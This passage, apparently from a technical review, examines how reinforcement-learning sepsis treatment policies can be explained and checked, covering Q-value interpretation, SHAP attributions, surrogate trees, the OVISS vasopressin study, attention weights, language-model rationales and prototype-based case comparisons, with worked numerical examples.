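A recommendation depends on the differences between 25 Q-values, one for each treatment. In the network that Raghu and colleagues built, the state value *V(s)* is the same for every treatment, so it cancels out when the policy compares them. A high lactate level, often a sign that tissues are short of oxygen, might lower *V(s)* by five points without affecting the choice, while slightly lower blood pressure might determine the choice by raising one treatment's advantage by 0.2. Asking which inputs made a Q-value low may therefore explain the patient's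 prognosis instead of the choice of treatment. Nanayakkara and colleagues ranked the inputs to their cardiovascular policy by how much the Q-values changed, averaged over all treatments, so their ranking mixes effects on prognosis with effects on treatment choice.

A Q-value predicts the total future reward if the policy is followed, which no hospital can check by counting past patients. It also combines different outcomes into one number. Raghu and colleagues scored survival as 15 and death as −15, with smaller rewards along the way. A Q-value of 9 could mean an 80% chance of survival and no other rewards. It could also mean an 85% chance of survival, which gives an expected reward of 10.5, minus 1.5 for an expected period of worsening organ failure. The network outputs 9 for both patients, though a doctor might treat them differently.

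*What Did You Think Would Happen?* (Yau, Russell and Hadfield, 2020) proves that no general post-hoc method can recover the outcome an action was meant to achieve in traditional reinforcement learning. The paper instead proposes collecting the expected outcomes during training, alongside the Q-values. This helps a team building a new policy but not a hospital that receives a finished one.

### Values for treatments that nobody tried

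A network always produces 25 numbers, even for treatments that clinicians never gave to similar patients, whereas a table can leave those cells empty. The output doesn't show whether a number is an estimate based on thousands of similar cases or an extrapolation. Riachi and colleagues note that networks can overestimate unseen treatments even when the records come from an optimal policy. Such records contain few bad choices for the network to learn from.

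In *Is Deep Reinforcement Learning Ready for Practical Applications in Healthcare?*, Lu, Shahn and colleagues (2020) trained similar networks on data from 7,956 sepsis patients. For patients with SOFA scores below 5, the networks were five to seven times as likely as physicians to recommend vasopressors. Physicians commonly gave the sickest patients the maximum dose of both treatments, but the networks rarely recommended it.

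Researchers explain the low doses for the sickest patients in two ways. Raghu and colleagues suggested that there were too few such patients in the data. In *Offline reinforcement learning with uncertainty for treatment strategies in sepsis*, Liu, Greenstein and colleagues (2021) attribute the bias against aggressive treatment to confounding, because the patients who receive the most treatment are also the most likely to die. Gottesman and colleagues gave a similar explanation, stressing the absence of untreated severely ill patients. If the problem were only scarcity, a larger database would solve it. But if doctors almost always treat such patients aggressively, a database ten times as large would still contain hardly any untreated ones. The second explanation seems stronger, since it also predicts the direction of the error.

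However, not all neural policies undertreat the sickest patients. The cardiovascular policy from Nanayakkara and colleagues recommended vasopressors more and more often as patients approached death, while clinicians gave them only about 40% of the time, and less often in the last ten hours. The result held when the team changed the training method. They suggest that some families had decided to end treatment and that the data did not record this. If so, the missing information could also have biased the policy, because the records would show patients dying after their vasopressors stopped, as if stopping the drug had caused the death. A clinician could not discover this by studying the network, because such decisions were not among its inputs.

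Liu and colleagues estimate the confidence of each recommendation, mark treatments that are rare in the data, and offer several options. This gives a clinician some information about how well the data support each recommendation, which the Q-values leave out.

### Memory of earlier hours

The network in Raghu and colleagues' later paper receives only the current four-hour block. Policies with a recurrent network also use a running summary of earlier blocks, so they can give different recommendations for two patients with identical current measurements because of something that happened ten hours ago. The summary does not show which event made the difference.

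Removing the memory can make a policy worse. When Lu and colleagues left past treatment out of the state, their network recommended a vasopressor at every time point, which they call obviously harmful. They attribute this to the fact that heavily treated patients are less likely to receive more treatment and also tend to do worse. Without a record of past doses, the network compares them with patients who have had little treatment and are still receiving it, so more treatment looks better than it is. Their main version adds the total past dose of each drug to the state. A clinician can read those totals, but the recurrent summary of the other measurements is still opaque.

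### When two doses are almost tied

Suppose survival scores 1 and death scores 0, so a Q-value is an estimated chance of survival. For one patient, the network's average estimate over many training runs is 0.71 for 1.5 litres of fluid alone and 0.70 for a small amount of fluid with a vasopressor. In any single run, each estimate has a random error with a standard deviation of 0.03. If the errors are independent and normally distributed, the difference between the two estimates has an average of 0.01 and this standard deviation:

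$$\sqrt{0.03^2 + 0.03^2} \approx 0.042$$

The order reverses whenever the difference falls below zero, which happens in about 41% of runs. Two separately trained networks would disagree about this patient about 48% of the time (2 × 0.41 × 0.59). Reversals are less common when errors affect both treatments alike, falling to about 23% of runs when the errors have a correlation of 0.9.

A near-tie between treatments may matter little to the patient, but it complicates explanation. A method might correctly report that low blood pressure tipped one network towards the vasopressor, but if another network recommends fluid for the same patient, that explanation describes a chance result of training.

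Nanayakkara and colleagues explain that near-ties are common because Q-values are calculated as if every later decision will be the best available. If the policy makes a poor choice for a stable patient, it can correct it an hour later, so the choice hardly affects the total. In their cardiovascular policy, the Q-values for different treatments moved further apart as patients deteriorated, but so did the estimates of networks trained on different samples of patients. The differences between treatments were therefore largest for the patients whose estimates were least certain.

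Small changes in a network's weights can change which treatment it recommends. *The Phenomenon of Policy Churn* (2022) reports that in deep Q-networks learning Atari video games, a single update typically changed the preferred action in about 10% of all states. The figure may not apply to networks trained on hospital records, because a game-playing network keeps collecting new data.

Lu and colleagues measured the instability more directly for sepsis. They started from a baseline network with one-hour blocks and changed one design choice at a time. Each alternative was reasonable, except perhaps omitting past doses, though earlier sepsis networks had omitted them too.

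| Change to the baseline | Effect on the recommendations |
|---|---|
| Different random starting weights | Similar use of fluid, different use of vasopressors |
| Four-hour blocks | Vasopressors 40% more often, fluid alone 34% less often |
| A different type of recurrent network | Fluid considerably more often |
| Long-term instead of short-term reward | More high doses of fluid; in one version, the maximum dose 40% of the time |
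| No record of past doses | A vasopressor at every time point |

The first result is the most troubling because networks that differed only in their random starting weights had similar estimated values but used vasopressors differently, so the usual evaluation gave no reason to prefer one over another. Some of the other effects may also be partly due to chance, because the team trained five networks for each setting and kept the one with the highest estimated value. The team compared total counts of each treatment and did not report how often two networks disagreed about the same patient. That rate must be at least as high as the counts imply and could be much higher.

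Lu and colleagues suggest finding situations in which networks trained in different ways agree, and asking clinicians to review those recommendations. This would avoid explaining choices that the next training run might reverse, though networks trained on the same records can share a mistake.

### How the reward shapes the policy

The reward guides training, but a finished network contains no readable trace of it. Raghu and colleagues used this formula for each step before the last:

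$$r = -0.025\,[\text{SOFA unchanged and above 0}] - 0.125\,\Delta\text{SOFA} - 2\tanh(\Delta\text{lactate})$$

The bracket equals 1 if the condition holds and 0 otherwise, Δ is the change since the previous step, and tanh limits the effect of large changes. The formula penalises worsening and rewards improvement, but a policy could in principle score well by letting lactate rise sharply and then bringing it down slowly. If a patient's lactate jumps by 4 units in one step and then falls by 1 unit in each of the next four, the jump subtracts about 2.0 points and the four falls add about 6.1. Lactate is back at its starting level, but the policy has gained about 4.1 points, more than a quarter of the reward for survival.

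*A Unified Benchmark for Dynamic Medical Treatment Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes that the cardiovascular part of SOFA depends on the vasopressor dose. Starting the drug can therefore raise the score before the patient's condition has changed. In the formula above, a three-point rise lowers the reward by only 0.375, so this effect is unlikely to be the main reason for the low doses in severe sepsis, but it does favor lower doses.

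*Deep Normed Embeddings for Patient Representation* (Nanayakkara, Clermont and colleagues, 2022) tested how much the reward matters. Its policies chose among nine combinations of fluid and vasopressor every hour. One policy received only terminal rewards, given at the end of the stay. For two others, the team trained a separate network to estimate each patient's risk on a scale from 0 to 1, and added rewards when the risk fell. The first of these two policies received 0.375 times the fall in risk. The second received ten times as much, minus a penalty while the risk was above 0.5. For each reward, the team trained several networks and combined them, either by averaging their recommendations or by averaging their Q-values before choosing a treatment.

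| Reward | No treatment, averaged recommendations | No treatment, averaged Q-values | Any vasopressor, averaged Q-values |
|---|---|---|---|
| Terminal only | 52.68% | 65.00% | about 6% |
| First risk-based reward | 18.33% | 26.40% | about 43% |
| Second risk-based reward | 28.61% | 32.16% | about 9% |

Clinicians gave no treatment in 27.78% of states and a vasopressor in about 17%. With terminal rewards only, the policy left about twice as many states untreated as the clinicians did. With the second risk-based reward, the policy left close to the same share untreated as the clinicians, but it recommended the higher fluid dose without a vasopressor in 58% of states, compared with 32% for clinicians.

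The first risk-based reward is the most puzzling, because it hardly changes the goal. If a patient's risk falls from 0.6 to 0.4 and then to 0.1, the added rewards total 0.375 × (0.6 − 0.1), or about 0.19, whatever the risk was in between. This total can never exceed 0.375, while the rewards for survival and death differ by up to 30 points. Riachi and colleagues explain that, in theory, adding rewards of essentially this kind does not change the best policy. Yet vasopressor use rose from about 6% to 43%. This may be partly because the risk-based versions also gave survivors a smaller final reward if they were still at risk on discharge. The rest of the increase probably comes from how networks learn from limited data, which a clinician could not predict from the reward formula.

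Late rewards do not always lead to less treatment. In the experiments by Lu and colleagues, long-term rewards led to more. The available treatments also affect what a policy recommends. Gottesman and colleagues found that one policy overused intubation because it had no other way to treat patients who needed more care, and the overuse disappeared when they added fluids and vasopressors to the options. An explanation based on inputs would have correctly shown that the policy intubated sicker patients, but not that the lack of other treatments caused the overuse.

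## What do feature scores, simplified trees and written rationales reveal?

A hospital that already has a trained policy can only explain it after training. It can score each input's importance, imitate the policy with a small decision tree, summarise the recommendations over many patients, or display attention weights and written reasons. Each method gives real information, but not always about the calculation that produced the recommendation.

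### Dividing an output among its inputs

Feature attribution gives each input variable a score for its contribution to an output. The most common scores come from the Shapley value, a formula from game theory for dividing a group's earnings fairly among its members. In a model, the "members" are the variables. We add them one at a time, in every possible order, and average how much the output changes when a given variable joins. With only two variables, the first one's share is:

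$$\phi_1 = \tfrac{1}{2}\big[v(\{1\}) - v(\varnothing)\big] + \tfrac{1}{2}\big[v(\{1,2\}) - v(\{2\})\big]$$

Here *v* is the model's average output when only the variables in the brackets are known. A common way to treat a variable as unknown is to fill in values from other patients and average the results.

Take an invented patient with low blood pressure and high lactate, and a policy that chooses between a vasopressor and fluid alone:

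| Known variables | Q-value, vasopressor | Q-value, fluid alone | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 75 | 77 | −2 |
| Blood pressure only | 70 | 67 | 3 |
| Lactate only | 60 | 60 | 0 |
| Both | 62 | 53 | 9 |

The policy recommends the vasopressor because its Q-value is nine points higher. Blood pressure raises the difference by 5 if we add it first (from −2 to 3) and by 9 if we add it second (from 0 to 9), so its Shapley value is the average, 7. Lactate raises the difference by 2 if we add it first and by 6 if we add it second, so its Shapley value is 4. The two values sum to 11, the full change from −2 to 9.

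If the software instead attributes the vasopressor's Q-value, rather than the difference, the scores change. Blood pressure changes that value by −5 or +2, an average of −1.5, while lactate changes it by −15 or −8, an average of −11.5. Lactate now looks far more important, because the Q-value reflects the patient's prognosis as well as the choice of treatment. A chart of Shapley values for a treatment policy is therefore hard to interpret unless it is labeled with the output that was divided among the features.

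With 48 variables there are about 280 trillion combinations of known and unknown variables, so practical software uses shortcuts. The best-known family is SHAP, short for Shapley Additive Explanations. *ABC’S of AI* (Murray, Bauer and colleagues, 2026), a guide for clinicians on appraising studies of AI tools, defines SHAP as giving each variable a number for its influence on the recommendation, which helps clinicians understand the reason behind it. The numbers do show which variables a recommendation depends on, but the claim that they help clinicians understand the reason is overstated, because they leave out the evidence for the recommendation. A score of 7 for blood pressure would be the same whether the network had learned the pattern from thousands of patients or from a handful.

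### Why a patient is in a cluster, and why the cluster gets its dose

Sivaraman and colleagues used SHAP in their interface for the AI Clinician, but applied it to the clustering. They used it to score the variables in 750 XGBoost classifiers, one per cluster. XGBoost adds up many small decision trees, each fitted to the errors left by the earlier ones. In their study, clinicians saw a chart showing the five variables that contributed most to a patient's cluster and how far each was from the average.

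They did this because explanation methods made for reinforcement learning generally needed either a different way of training the policy or an accurate model of how patients change over time. The clustering also strongly affects the output because it determines which patients share a recommendation.

But the chart explains only why the patient is in the cluster. Suppose it lists low blood pressure, high lactate and a fast heart rate for a cluster whose recommended treatment is fluid. If someone randomly shuffled the recommended treatments among all 750 clusters, the new policy would be absurd, but every chart would stay the same because the classifiers never used the recommended treatments. The policy chooses the dose using Q-values, which were estimated from what happened to past patients in that cluster and in the clusters they moved to.

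Past doses make the chart easier to misread. They are among the variables that define the AI Clinician's clusters, so a recent vasopressor dose could appear near the top of the chart. A clinician might take that as a reason to give more of the drug, when it shows only that recent treatment helped to place the patient in that cluster.

The choice of tools also affects the chart. Sivaraman and colleagues compared several classifiers and scoring methods, and preferred XGBoost with SHAP because its explanations were more concise and made more clinical sense. Selecting for these qualities helps make a chart readable but is a poor way to ensure it is accurate. If the algorithm had grouped patients for a clinically odd reason, this approach would favour a chart that omitted it.

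Explaining how this policy assigns patients to clusters does not require a classifier. K-means assigns patients by distance, so one could calculate exactly how much each variable contributes to making the patient's own centroid closer than the next one. This would explain the assignment faithfully, but not the dose. Clinicians nevertheless rated the recommendations as more useful with the SHAP chart than with text alone.

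### Scoring a model that imitates the policy

Other researchers compute feature scores from a model that predicts the treatment itself, as the AI Clinician's developers did with random forests. *Learning Preference-Based Objectives from Clinical Narratives for Dynamic Sepsis Treatment* (2026) does the same, with separate forests for fluid and vasopressor doses. The scores come from permutation importance, which measures how much shuffling one variable's values among the patients worsens the predictions. If shuffling blood pressure lowers a forest's accuracy from 80% to 65%, blood pressure has an importance of 15 percentage points.

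In *Deep reinforcement learning extracts the optimal sepsis treatment policy from treatment records*, Choi, Oh and colleagues (2024) also used a random forest to compare a neural policy with physicians. They trained their network 500 times on 16,744 admissions and kept the version with the highest estimated survival rate. The factors that differed most between the policy and the physicians were age, the SOFA score, blood urea nitrogen (a waste product that builds up when the kidneys fail) and the shock index (heart rate divided by systolic blood pressure).

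Unlike the cluster chart, these rankings concern the treatment. But they describe the forest, which may reach the same predictions as the network in a different way. For example, the shock index is calculated from the heart rate, so a forest can predict well from the index even if the network relies on the heart rate directly. Permutation can also mislead when two variables are closely related. Shuffling one leaves the other in place, so the predictions may hardly get worse, and both variables can look unimportant even when the forest needs at least one of them.

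### Turning a network into a short tree

A surrogate tree imitates the policy with a series of yes-or-no questions about the patient. To make one, researchers collect many patient states and record the network's output for each. An algorithm then searches for the question, such as whether mean blood pressure is below 65 mmHg, that best separates states with different outputs. It splits the states into two groups, repeats the search in each group, and stops at a chosen depth. Researchers then measure the tree's fidelity, the share of states in which it recommends the same treatment as the network.

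In *From Black Box to Bedside*, a 2025 NeurIPS workshop paper, Lan, Yu and Charles distilled deep Q-networks trained on MIMIC-III into three kinds of tree, which they call greedy, probabilistic and Q-regression. Broadly, a greedy tree learns only which treatment the network scores highest, a probabilistic tree learns how highly the network scores each treatment relative to the others, and a Q-regression tree predicts the Q-values themselves. The last two can retain information about near-ties between treatments that a greedy tree discards.

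Before distillation, they changed how the network learned. Behaviour cloning means training a model to copy clinicians' choices, and one can add it to the usual training as a penalty:

$$\text{loss} = \text{error in the Q-values} + \lambda \times \text{penalty for departing from clinicians}$$

A larger regularisation weight λ brings the network's treatment choices closer to the clinicians'. With this kind of regularisation, agreement with clinicians rose from 0.231 to 0.906 without a fall in the policy's estimated value. The distilled trees had a fidelity of at least 0.998.

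The rise in agreement came from making the policy more conventional, before anyone built a tree, so it is not a result about explanation. A tree that imitates such a network largely describes what clinicians already do. The network would change patients' care only in the remaining 9.4% of decisions, where it departs from clinicians.

A fidelity of 0.998 is high enough to cover the network's departures from practice too. The tree and the network disagree in only 0.2% of states. Even if all of these fall among the 9.4% where the network departs from practice, the tree still matches the network in about 98% of those departures, assuming both figures describe the same network and patients. With a fidelity of 0.95, the tree could be wrong about more than half of them.

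Where a simplified tree disagrees with the network can matter more than how often. In a hypothetical set of 1,000 patient states, 50 belong to the sickest patients. The network withholds vasopressors in all 50, a fault that several research groups found in real policies. The tree matches the network in the other 950 states but recommends starting a vasopressor for low blood pressure in these 50. Its fidelity is 95% overall but zero for the sickest patients. A doctor who reads the tree would see a sensible rule and approve a policy that does the opposite.

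This pattern of errors is plausible because a tree of limited depth has only a few splits, and the algorithm chooses those that correct the most errors overall. It would choose a split that corrects 60 errors among the many mildly ill patients over one that corrects all 50 errors among the sickest. Researchers can guard against this by reporting fidelity separately for each level of severity and for the states in which the policy and the clinicians disagree.

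They should also compare the tree's fidelity with that of a trivial tree. If a network recommends the same treatment in 95% of states, a tree with no splits that always recommends that treatment has 95% fidelity. Depth also affects how readable a tree is and how many treatments it can recommend. Lan and colleagues describe their trees as shallow and human-readable. Each level of yes-or-no questions can double the number of end points, so a tree with three levels has at most eight, and one with ten levels can have 1,024. A policy that uses all 25 combinations of fluid and vasopressor doses needs at least five levels.

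A good surrogate tree shows what the policy recommends for which patients, and which measurements separate them. It does not show how many past patients support each recommendation, although a team could add those counts to the tree's leaves. When the tree matches the network almost perfectly, there is little reason to keep the network, because a hospital could use the tree as the policy and evaluate it directly. Some researchers learn such trees from the data without training a network first.

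### From a population summary to a bedside rule

Researchers can summarise a policy's recommendations without a surrogate by applying the policy to recorded patients and counting what it recommends. The most prominent recent example is *Optimal Vasopressin Initiation in Septic Shock* (OVISS), by Kalimouttou, Kennedy and colleagues (2025). It concerns patients with septic shock who are already receiving noradrenaline, the usual first vasopressor. Doctors may add a second one, vasopressin, but there is little evidence from trials on when to start it.

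The team trained a policy on 3,608 patients from five Californian hospitals. Every hour, it recommends either starting vasopressin or not. They then applied it to 10,217 patients from 227 other American hospitals, and compared its recommendations with what the doctors did:

| | Clinicians | Learned policy |
|---|---|---|
| Patients started on vasopressin | 31% | 87% |
| Median time after onset of shock | 5 hours | 4 hours |
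| Median noradrenaline dose at the start (micrograms per kg per minute) | 0.37 | 0.20 |
| Median SOFA score at the start | 9 | 7 |
| Median lactate at the start (mmol/L) | 3.6 | 2.5 |

This shows what the policy recommends for the population as a whole. Readers can see, without looking inside the model, that it would almost triple the use of vasopressin.

The median noradrenaline dose of 0.20 in the right-hand column suggests earlier use of vasopressin in general, but it is not a threshold for starting the drug. A quarter of the policy's starts came at doses of 0.08 or less, and another quarter at 0.45 or more. The review *Optimizing Timing and Dose of Starting Norepinephrine and Vasopressin in Septic Shock* comes close to treating the median as a threshold when it cites it among the evidence for starting vasopressin at lower noradrenaline doses than guidelines recommend.

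Medians of separate variables may not even describe a real patient. Suppose a policy starts vasopressin in three patients:

| Patient | Noradrenaline dose | Lactate |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0.05 | 6.0 |
| B | 0.20 | 1.0 |
| C | 0.60 | 2.5 |

The median dose is 0.20 and the median lactate is 2.5, but no patient had both values. A doctor who waited until both values reached their medians would treat only patient C at this point, although the policy recommended treating all three.

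The medians also leave out the hours in which the policy recommended waiting. If the policy recommended starting vasopressin in 100 of 1,000 patient-hours with a noradrenaline dose of about 0.20, the median dose at the start could still be 0.20, even though the policy would usually recommend waiting at that dose. A bedside rule would have to be based on the probability of starting given the patient's condition, which can't be calculated from the published medians because they only describe patients when the policy recommended starting.

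Differences between the hospitals show the same thing in real data. The policy's median starting dose was 0.16 in MIMIC-IV, which comes from one Boston hospital, and 0.35 in the eICU database, which covers 208 hospitals. In MIMIC-IV, the policy even started vasopressin later than clinicians did, at a median of five hours compared with four. One likely reason is that the medians cover different groups of patients. Clinicians started the drug in 1,485 patients, while the policy recommended it for 2,649, probably including some whose condition worsened only later.

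HospiMedica's *AI Helps Optimize Therapy Selection and Dosing for Septic Shock* reports that Romain Pirracchio, the study's senior author, said there was "no one-size-fits-all rule" and argued for individual decisions, which fits these figures. A fixed threshold is a different treatment policy and needs its own test. *Protocol and Statistical Analysis Plan for the Vasopressin for Septic Shock Pragmatic* describes a trial that will test two. It assigns hospitals to start vasopressin when the combined dose of other vasopressors, expressed as noradrenaline, reaches 0.1 or 0.4, though clinicians may depart from the threshold for individual patients. The trial will compare the two thresholds with each other, but not with the OVISS policy.

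### What input scores cannot add to the summary

Kalimouttou and colleagues also calculated SHAP values for the moments when their policy recommended starting vasopressin. These values are more informative than medians for a single patient because they concern one decision. But SHAP can score only the variables the model received, and the OVISS data did not include the source of the infection, culture results or the time it took to control the source.

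Murray and colleagues warn of *state aliasing*, where a model treats different situations as identical because its inputs do not distinguish them. Suppose two patients have the same current measurements, but one is recovering on the right antibiotic and the other is getting worse on the wrong one. If the inputs include neither the antibiotic nor the trend, both patients get the same recommendation and the same SHAP values. Even if the SHAP values are accurate, they do not show that this information is missing.

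Feature scores also don't show the reward used to train the policy. Murray and colleagues report that it subtracted 20 points for a death and added one for a reduction in the noradrenaline dose. They worry that small hourly rewards could add up and outweigh the penalty for death. If the policy favoured vasopressin partly because the drug lets doctors reduce noradrenaline, which earns points, a high SHAP value for the noradrenaline dose would look clinically reasonable and would not reveal this cause.

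OVISS reports lower mortality where care resembled the policy's recommendations, with an odds ratio of 0.81 (95% confidence interval 0.73 to 0.91). That result doesn't validate the explanation, and it may be confounded. With an E-value of 1.46, an unrecorded factor could account for the whole association if it were linked to both treatment and death by a risk ratio of about 1.46 each. Antibiotic treatment could be such a factor, since the study covers sepsis patients but has no data on it. Natalie Achamallah, a critical-care physician quoted in CHEST Physician's *Study shows earlier vasopressin initiation for sepsis reduced in-hospital mortality*, thinks the study supports earlier vasopressin but doesn't show that reinforcement learning leads to better decisions than clinicians make.

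Kalimouttou and colleagues also compared the policy with three simple rules, such as starting vasopressin when lactate exceeds 4 or noradrenaline exceeds 0.7. Murray and colleagues object that current guidelines already favour earlier use, and propose lactate above 2, noradrenaline above 0.25, or six hours from the onset of shock. If one of these rules did as well as the policy, a hospital could use it instead and would not need to explain the policy.

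### Attention weights

Some networks contain a component that seems to explain them without a separate method. An attention layer calculates a weight for each input and multiplies the input by it, so inputs with small weights have less effect on later layers. Kumar, Saran and colleagues (2026), in *Attention-Based Offline Reinforcement Learning and Clustering for Interpretable Sepsis Treatment*, built such a layer into a policy with 30 inputs and four possible recommendations (no treatment, fluids, vasopressors or both). They plot one patient's measurements over time, with thicker lines for higher attention weights, and mean blood pressure has by far the thickest line.

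These weights were part of the network's calculation, which is an advantage over a chart made afterwards. However, they show how much of an input passes through the first step, not what later layers do with it. Suppose blood pressure and lactate both have a standardised value of 1. Their attention weights are 0.6 and 0.2, but the next layer multiplies the results by 0.1 and 0.9. Blood pressure then contributes 0.06 and lactate 0.18, so lactate has three times the effect despite its lower attention weight.

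The larger problem is that the network doesn't always make the final choice. Kumar and colleagues combine it with XGBoost and TabNet models that predict treatments from the same measurements. If either model gives fluids or vasopressors a probability above a set threshold, the system overrides the reinforcement-learning policy and recommends that treatment, or the more probable one if both treatments qualify. The team describes this as a conservative safety rule. When it applies, the attention plot shows a calculation that did not determine the recommendation. A clinician would need to know which model made the choice before looking at the plot.

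### Reasons written after the choice

Kumar and colleagues also produce explanations in plain English. After their system selects a treatment, it searches a library of expert knowledge about sepsis for passages relevant to the patient's condition and that treatment. It then gives the condition, treatment and passages to a language model, Llama 3.2-Vision, and instructs it to explain the treatment. In one of the two printed examples, the reasons given for a vasopressor are persistent low blood pressure and raised lactate.

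The language model was given the treatment and asked to explain it, without access to the Q-values, the attention weights or the override rule. A doctor might well give the same reason, and a knowledgeable reader could have written it without seeing the policy. Kumar and colleagues call the rationales clinically sound, but do not test whether they match what determined the choice. A simple test would be to have the language model explain a treatment that the system had rejected. If the explanation were just as fluent, the text would be no evidence that the recommendation was right.

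*Evaluable Language-Model Treatment Policies for Sepsis Resuscitation via Offline Value-Guided Selection* (Pei, Bo and colleagues, 2026) uses one language model to help choose the treatment and another to write the explanation. The first model, trained to imitate clinicians, reads the patient's measurements as labelled text and gives a probability to each of the 25 treatments. The system draws eight candidates according to these probabilities. A numerical network then ranks them by estimated value, excluding those on which its two estimates disagree too much, unless that would leave no candidates. The second language model writes a rationale only after the system has selected the top candidate. Its inputs are that treatment and up to four recent sets of measurements.

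Pei and colleagues express the separation as a product. In simplified notation:

$$p(\text{treatment}, \text{text}) = p(\text{treatment} \mid \text{patient}) \times p(\text{text} \mid \text{patient}, \text{treatment})$$

The written rationale is based on the recommended treatment and has no influence on it. This design is deliberate, because readers can mistake a fluent justification for evidence of benefit, and because the wording of an explanation should not change a dose. The paper states that the rationale does not describe the computation that produced the recommendation.

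An example shows how much it can leave out. Suppose the first model gives a certain vasopressor dose a probability of 20%, and the numerical network ranks that dose highest of all 25 treatments. The system recommends it whenever it appears at least once among the eight candidates, which happens with this probability:

$$1 - (1 - 0.2)^8 \approx 0.83$$

Imitating clinicians alone would select this vasopressor dose 20% of the time, but the ranking raises that to 80%. The decisive reason for the recommendation is therefore the network's estimate that this dose leads to better outcomes. The model that writes the rationale never receives that estimate, and it was trained on examples that paired clinicians' own treatments with reasons. Its rationale might mention low blood pressure, which could be true and relevant, but it cannot explain why the vasopressor was ranked above the alternatives.

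On 500 test patients, the policy's estimated value exceeded the clinicians' by 0.214 (95% confidence interval 0.091 to 0.300), on a scale from −1 for death to +1 for survival. This result concerns treatment selection and would be the same if the system wrote no text. A clinician who wants to know why the system chose a dose would get a more faithful, though less readable, explanation from the 25 probabilities and the candidates' estimated values than from the prose.

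The rationale can still help a doctor review the patient's condition, though this is different from showing how the policy works. The doctor can check every measurement it cites against the screen and may notice that it relies on an out-of-date blood pressure reading.

### Using an imperfect explanation to find errors

Defenders of post-hoc methods can accept most of these objections and reply that an inexact explanation can still expose a fault. The charts that grouped patients by SOFA score were crude, but they showed that a neural policy gave low vasopressor doses to the sickest patients. Murray and colleagues criticize OVISS, but they count its use of SHAP among the features that help clinicians assess the model.

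To check their data, Kumar and colleagues trained an XGBoost classifier to predict the treatment from the patient's measurements and a variable made of random numbers. The random variable had the lowest feature score (0.93), which reassured them that the classifier could separate signal from noise. Oxygen saturation had the highest (910.93). Ethnicity scored 116.90, above systolic blood pressure (104.86), but they do not comment on this.

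The score doesn't prove that their policy treats patients differently because of ethnicity. It belongs to a classifier, and ethnicity may be a proxy for the hospital, illnesses missing from the data, or past unequal care. Drawing a firm conclusion would repeat the mistake that journalists are said to have made about race and the COMPAS score. Still, the ranking is a good reason to investigate.

Approximate explanations are harder to defend when they turn up nothing suspicious. Suppose 30% of policies have a serious fault, and an approximate explanation flags 60% of the faulty policies and 20% of the sound ones. The probability that a flagged policy is faulty is 0.18/(0.18 + 0.14), or about 56%, which easily justifies a closer look. For an unflagged policy, the probability is 0.12/(0.12 + 0.56), or about 18%, which is lower than 30% but much too high to treat the absence of a flag as proof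 of safety.

A worrying result, such as the ethnicity score, is also useful only if someone follows it up by testing the policy itself. *Formally Verifying and Explaining Sepsis Treatment Policies with COOL-MC* (Gross, 2026) does this by removing inputs from a trained policy. For the ethnicity score, a team could change only the ethnicity entry in the same patient records, rerun the complete system with its override rule, and count how many recommendations change.

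## Can a policy be checked through cases, trajectories and formal queries?

A team can also test a policy without simplifying it. It can compare the policy's recommendations with doctors' decisions for selected patients, find the records that the policy's estimated value depends on, or calculate what would happen to patients if its recommendations were followed. These checks use the policy itself, so fidelity is not a concern. But they need a model of how doctors treat patients or how patients respond, and that model may have errors.

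### Ten patients to compare

Matsson and Johansson (2021), in *Case-based off-policy policy evaluation using prototype learning*, compared the AI Clinician with physicians by closely examining ten *prototypes*. Each prototype is a real patient's history up to a certain time and represents a group of similar cases. A neural network selects the prototypes while it learns to predict which of the 25 treatments physicians will give. This network models the behaviour policy and is trained without the AI Clinician.

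The network begins with an *encoder*, which turns a patient's history into a point in an abstract space. The encoder is a recurrent network that receives 17 measurements and patient characteristics at each time step, plus the latest doses of fluid and vasopressor. Next comes the *prototype layer*, which holds ten points in the same space and computes the patient's similarity to each:

$$s_j = \exp\left(-\lVert e(h) - z_j \rVert^2\right)$$

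Here *e(h)* is the patient's point, *z* is the point of prototype *j*, and the double bars stand for the distance between them. The similarity is 1 if the points coincide and approaches zero as they move apart. A final layer converts only the two largest similarities into a probability for each treatment, so every prediction comes from a comparison with at most two past patients.

Suppose a new patient's point is 0.5 from prototype 7, 1.2 from prototype 9 and far from the rest. The similarities are exp(−0.25), or about 0.78, and exp(−1.44), or about 0.24. Dividing each similarity by their total gives the patient a membership of about 77% in prototype 7 and 23% in prototype 9.

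The prototypes start as arbitrary points. Training penalises prototypes that are too close together, and pulls patients and prototypes towards each other so that clear groups form. At regular intervals, it moves each prototype to the nearest real patient history. A doctor can therefore open the chart of the patient a prototype corresponds to, which is not possible with the AI Clinician's centroids.

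With ten prototypes, the network predicted the physicians' choice 57% of the time, compared with 62% for a recurrent network without prototypes and 38% for logistic regression. Increasing the number of prototypes to 50 or 100 made little difference.

Matsson and Johansson then looked up the AI Clinician's recommendation for each prototype. For prototype 7, a relatively healthy patient, the AI Clinician recommends a low dose of fluid, while physicians usually gave such patients nothing. For prototypes 6 and 9, it recommends a level-2 dose of fluid with a level-1 vasopressor, a combination physicians never gave to patients like these. The records therefore contain no evidence about this recommendation, and the AI Clinician's estimated value does not reflect it.

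In his later thesis, Matsson identifies prototype 9 as a case where the AI Clinician uses vasopressors more aggressively than physicians do, and suggests asking a clinical expert whether this is medically sound. He reports that every patient in the data is closest to prototype 7 or prototype 9 at the start of treatment, so the difference could affect many patients' first treatment.

However, the comparison covers very little of the policy, since ten patients fall in at most ten of the AI Clinician's 750 rows. Other patients close to prototype 9 may belong to rows with different recommendations. Averaging the recommendations over all patients in each group would cover more of the policy. The encoder also remains opaque, because a doctor can read the chart of prototype 9 but can't see why the network places a new patient close to it.

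### Where the estimated advantage comes from

Matsson and Johansson also used the groups to divide a policy's estimated value into parts:

$$V = \sum_{j=1}^{10} p_j V_j$$

At a given time step, *p* is the share of patients who belong to prototype *j* under the policy, and *Vⱼ* is their expected reward. Multiplying *p* by *Vⱼ* gives the group's contribution to the total.

At the first time step, the AI Clinician and the zero-drug policy, which never treats anyone, both had higher contributions from prototype 9 than the physicians did. Two steps later, the AI Clinician's contribution from this group was lower than the physicians', and it had a slight advantage for prototype 6 instead. But physicians never gave the recommended treatment to patients like prototype 6, so the data may not support that advantage.

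The prototypes also help explain the zero-drug policy's disputed high score. Prototype 3 is a patient who received aggressive treatment and probably had severe sepsis. A doctor can see from this one chart that few such patients count in the zero-drug policy's estimate, because physicians rarely left them untreated.

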